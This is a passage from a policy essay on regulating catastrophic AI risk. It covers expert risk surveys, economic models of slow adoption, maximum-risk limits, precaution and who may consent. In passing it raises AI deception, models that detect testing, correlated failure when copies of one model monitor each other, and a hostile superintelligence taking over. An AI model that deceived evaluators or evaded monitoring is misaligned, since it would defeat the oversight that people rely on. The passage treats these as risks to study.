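*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much gloomier answers from 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10%, assuming no new protections. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% when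 the experts assumed cost-effective protections.

But a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses would qualify even if nobody died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction. People live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed global institutions would not cause extinction unless something else killed the survivors.

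Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller kind of event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), which is less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, especially when they rate only the risks they specialise in.

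These figures are all beliefs about the risk, not observed frequencies. An airline can count crashes and flights, but superintelligence has never arrived, so there are no outcomes to count. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A planner can still act on a belief, but surveying ten times as many researchers would only show more precisely what researchers think, without making the danger any less uncertain.

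### Going slowly in order to learn

A planner can keep using cost-benefit analysis but include the value of what people learn by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster occurs at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

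In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the danger exists, and a real danger takes 20 years on average to strike. The chance that it would stay hidden for 20 years is about 37%. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate that the danger exists therefore falls to:

0.2 × 0.37 ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8%

A sector should switch once this year's gain is larger than the expected loss:

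chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of everything then lost

The old technology grows by 2% a year, half of the sectors that switch get stuck if disaster strikes, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The equations then give the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Years without disaster | Chance that the danger exists | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
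|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly because a sector that waits can still switch later, but may then be unable to switch back. More surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly after the early decades. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing. The planner discounts the future by 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size, compared with 500 times at 3.8% growth. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little.

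This result depends on the damage being irreversible. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became better than the old one. If the damage were smaller than the sector's output, gradual adoption could still be best, but faster growth would be a reason to speed it up. The model also works only when growth is below the discount rate, so it can't represent the 10% or 30% growth in other economists' models of AI.

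The model's assumption about learning is more doubtful. It assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion changes if people learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption then reveals the harms earlier, so regulators can respond earlier. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

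Gans's argument is convincing for harms like these, which people can usually notice and limit. It is much weaker for an AI takeover, because the first clear evidence might come too late to act on. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't fit that case well either. In their model, a disaster damages only the sectors using the technology, while a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone even if only one company had built it. Twenty safe years with chatbots would be little evidence that a far more capable system is safe, so for extinction risk, waiting is worthwhile only if researchers use the time to learn something relevant.

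### A limit on risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a maximum risk instead of weighing each risk against the benefits. Aviation rules require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the frequency of reactor core damage below once in 10,000 years of operation.

A similar limit for AI would set a maximum probability for a given outcome over a given period. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the nuclear figure, and damage to a reactor core doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. Gan's model of AI development uses a much looser limit of about 1% a month, or about 11% a year.

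The limit also has to cover the whole industry. If a regulator allowed ten companies each to run a 1% annual risk, and the risks were independent, the total annual risk would be almost 10%.

Showing that a system meets a risk limit would be harder than choosing the limit. To be 95% confident that something fails in fewer than one in 100 trials, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if the model can detect that it is being tested. Testers also cannot run any trials in which failure would mean extinction.

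Engineers partly solve this problem by measuring how often individual parts fail. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times should fail together only once in a million. But if one cause can disable all three, the figure may be close to one in 100. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant's outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. AI safeguards could also fail together, especially if a company uses copies of the same model to monitor one another.

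Companies' if-then commitments avoid some of these difficulties by setting limits on a model's capabilities, which are easier to test than the probability of catastrophe. But someone must still judge how much risk a given capability brings. When nobody can estimate that risk, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Companies may never be able to release a system if they must prove it is safe enough, and regulators may never be able to stop it if they must prove it is too dangerous.

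### Precaution

The precautionary principle puts more of the burden on the people who want to go ahead. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes it as a call to slow down and learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The 2023 open letter, which Acemoglu also signed, applied a strict form of it to AI by asking for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" (quoted in Gans, 2024).

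Almost any activity could conceivably cause irreparable harm, so the principle needs conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed a version that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It applies only when:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option already offers;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
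- those outcomes are realistic possibilities, not merely imaginable ones.

Advanced AI fits the first and third conditions fairly well. People who dismiss the danger would dispute the fourth, though the survey answers make it hard to call extinction merely imaginable. The second is the most debatable, because a patient with a terminal illness may badly need what superintelligence offers, even if someone healthy and comfortable may not.

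That patient also illustrates the usual objection to precaution, that inaction carries risk too. Bostrom's models count the people who would die while waiting for cures, and a country that holds back may leave a less careful rival to build the technology first. AI might also help prevent other catastrophes. If AI progress is slow, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributes only about 30% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI and the rest to other causes. A principle that forbids every option with a catastrophic worst case may forbid waiting as well as going ahead.

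Defenders of precaution can reply that a government can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, even though it can't bring back the people who died during it, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Growiec and Prettner also expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

The reply is strongest for a delay with a fixed end and a research plan. It is weaker for an open-ended ban, which might become permanent, and it doesn't help much if rivals keep developing AI. A government could also apply precaution selectively, allowing uses that are easy to reverse, where Gans's case for learning from experience is strongest, and holding back systems that might escape human control.

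Of the three approaches, cost-benefit analysis with learning depends most on the timeline. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of a hidden danger only from 20% to about 18%. If AGI is three years away, a planner has to find a faster way to learn or decide knowing little more than at the start. A maximum acceptable risk doesn't change with the date, though an earlier date leaves less time to show that a system meets it. The case for precaution changes least, because it depends on how bad and how permanent the worst outcome would be.

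### Who may accept the risk?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. His former colleague Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Even if Hubinger and Anthropic consider that risk worth taking, almost none of the people who would share it have had a say.

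Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation, but a surgeon asks the patient, who can refuse. Superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone because some people had agreed. But requiring everyone's consent would let a single person block any technology with widespread risks. It also wouldn't settle what to do about people who don't consent to waiting, such as those who will die without new treatments. A legitimate decision probably has to come from public institutions, after people have learned what the risks are and while they can still refuse.

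AI researchers can't speak for everyone else, and they disagree among themselves. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% chose the current pace. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The questions differed, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

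People also disagree about who will benefit. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The experts may know more about what AI can do, but they are also more likely to work in the industry that profits from it.

The Delphi panel rated AI's users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to its risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for managing them to developers and governments. This is normal in dangerous industries. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, so they rely on manufacturers and regulators. Saeri and colleagues argue that the standards, enforcement and liability rules that protect passengers are new or missing for AI. A developer that slows down to make its system safer pays the full cost in lost business, while most of the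 benefit goes to other people.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of killing everyone. Its shareholders' expected financial loss is $10 billion, while the expected loss to the world's 8.2 billion people is $82 trillion, even at $1 million per life, a tenth of the usual American figure. The company's leaders would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but the other deaths don't appear in the company's accounts.

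Companies that bear only part of the damage will also adopt a dangerous technology too soon. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, companies in the more harmful sectors bear a smaller share of the damage. If the new technology grew by 2.6% a year and 30 years passed without a disaster, about 92% of sectors would be using it, when the best share would be 29%. A tax equal to the expected damage that companies don't bear would correct this, but regulators would need to know that damage for each sector. A simpler policy is to let the less dangerous sectors choose whether to use the technology and keep it out of the others until a set date.

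Fines and lawsuits can make companies pay for smaller disasters, and compulsory insurance can ensure that they have the money. After human extinction there would be no courts and nobody to compensate, so rules against that risk have to take effect before anyone deploys a system that could cause it.

Governments don't bear all the harm from a global catastrophe either. American voters would get much of the benefit if the United States led in AI, but they make up only about 4% of the world's population. Even a well-informed national vote to accept the risk would leave out the other 96%.
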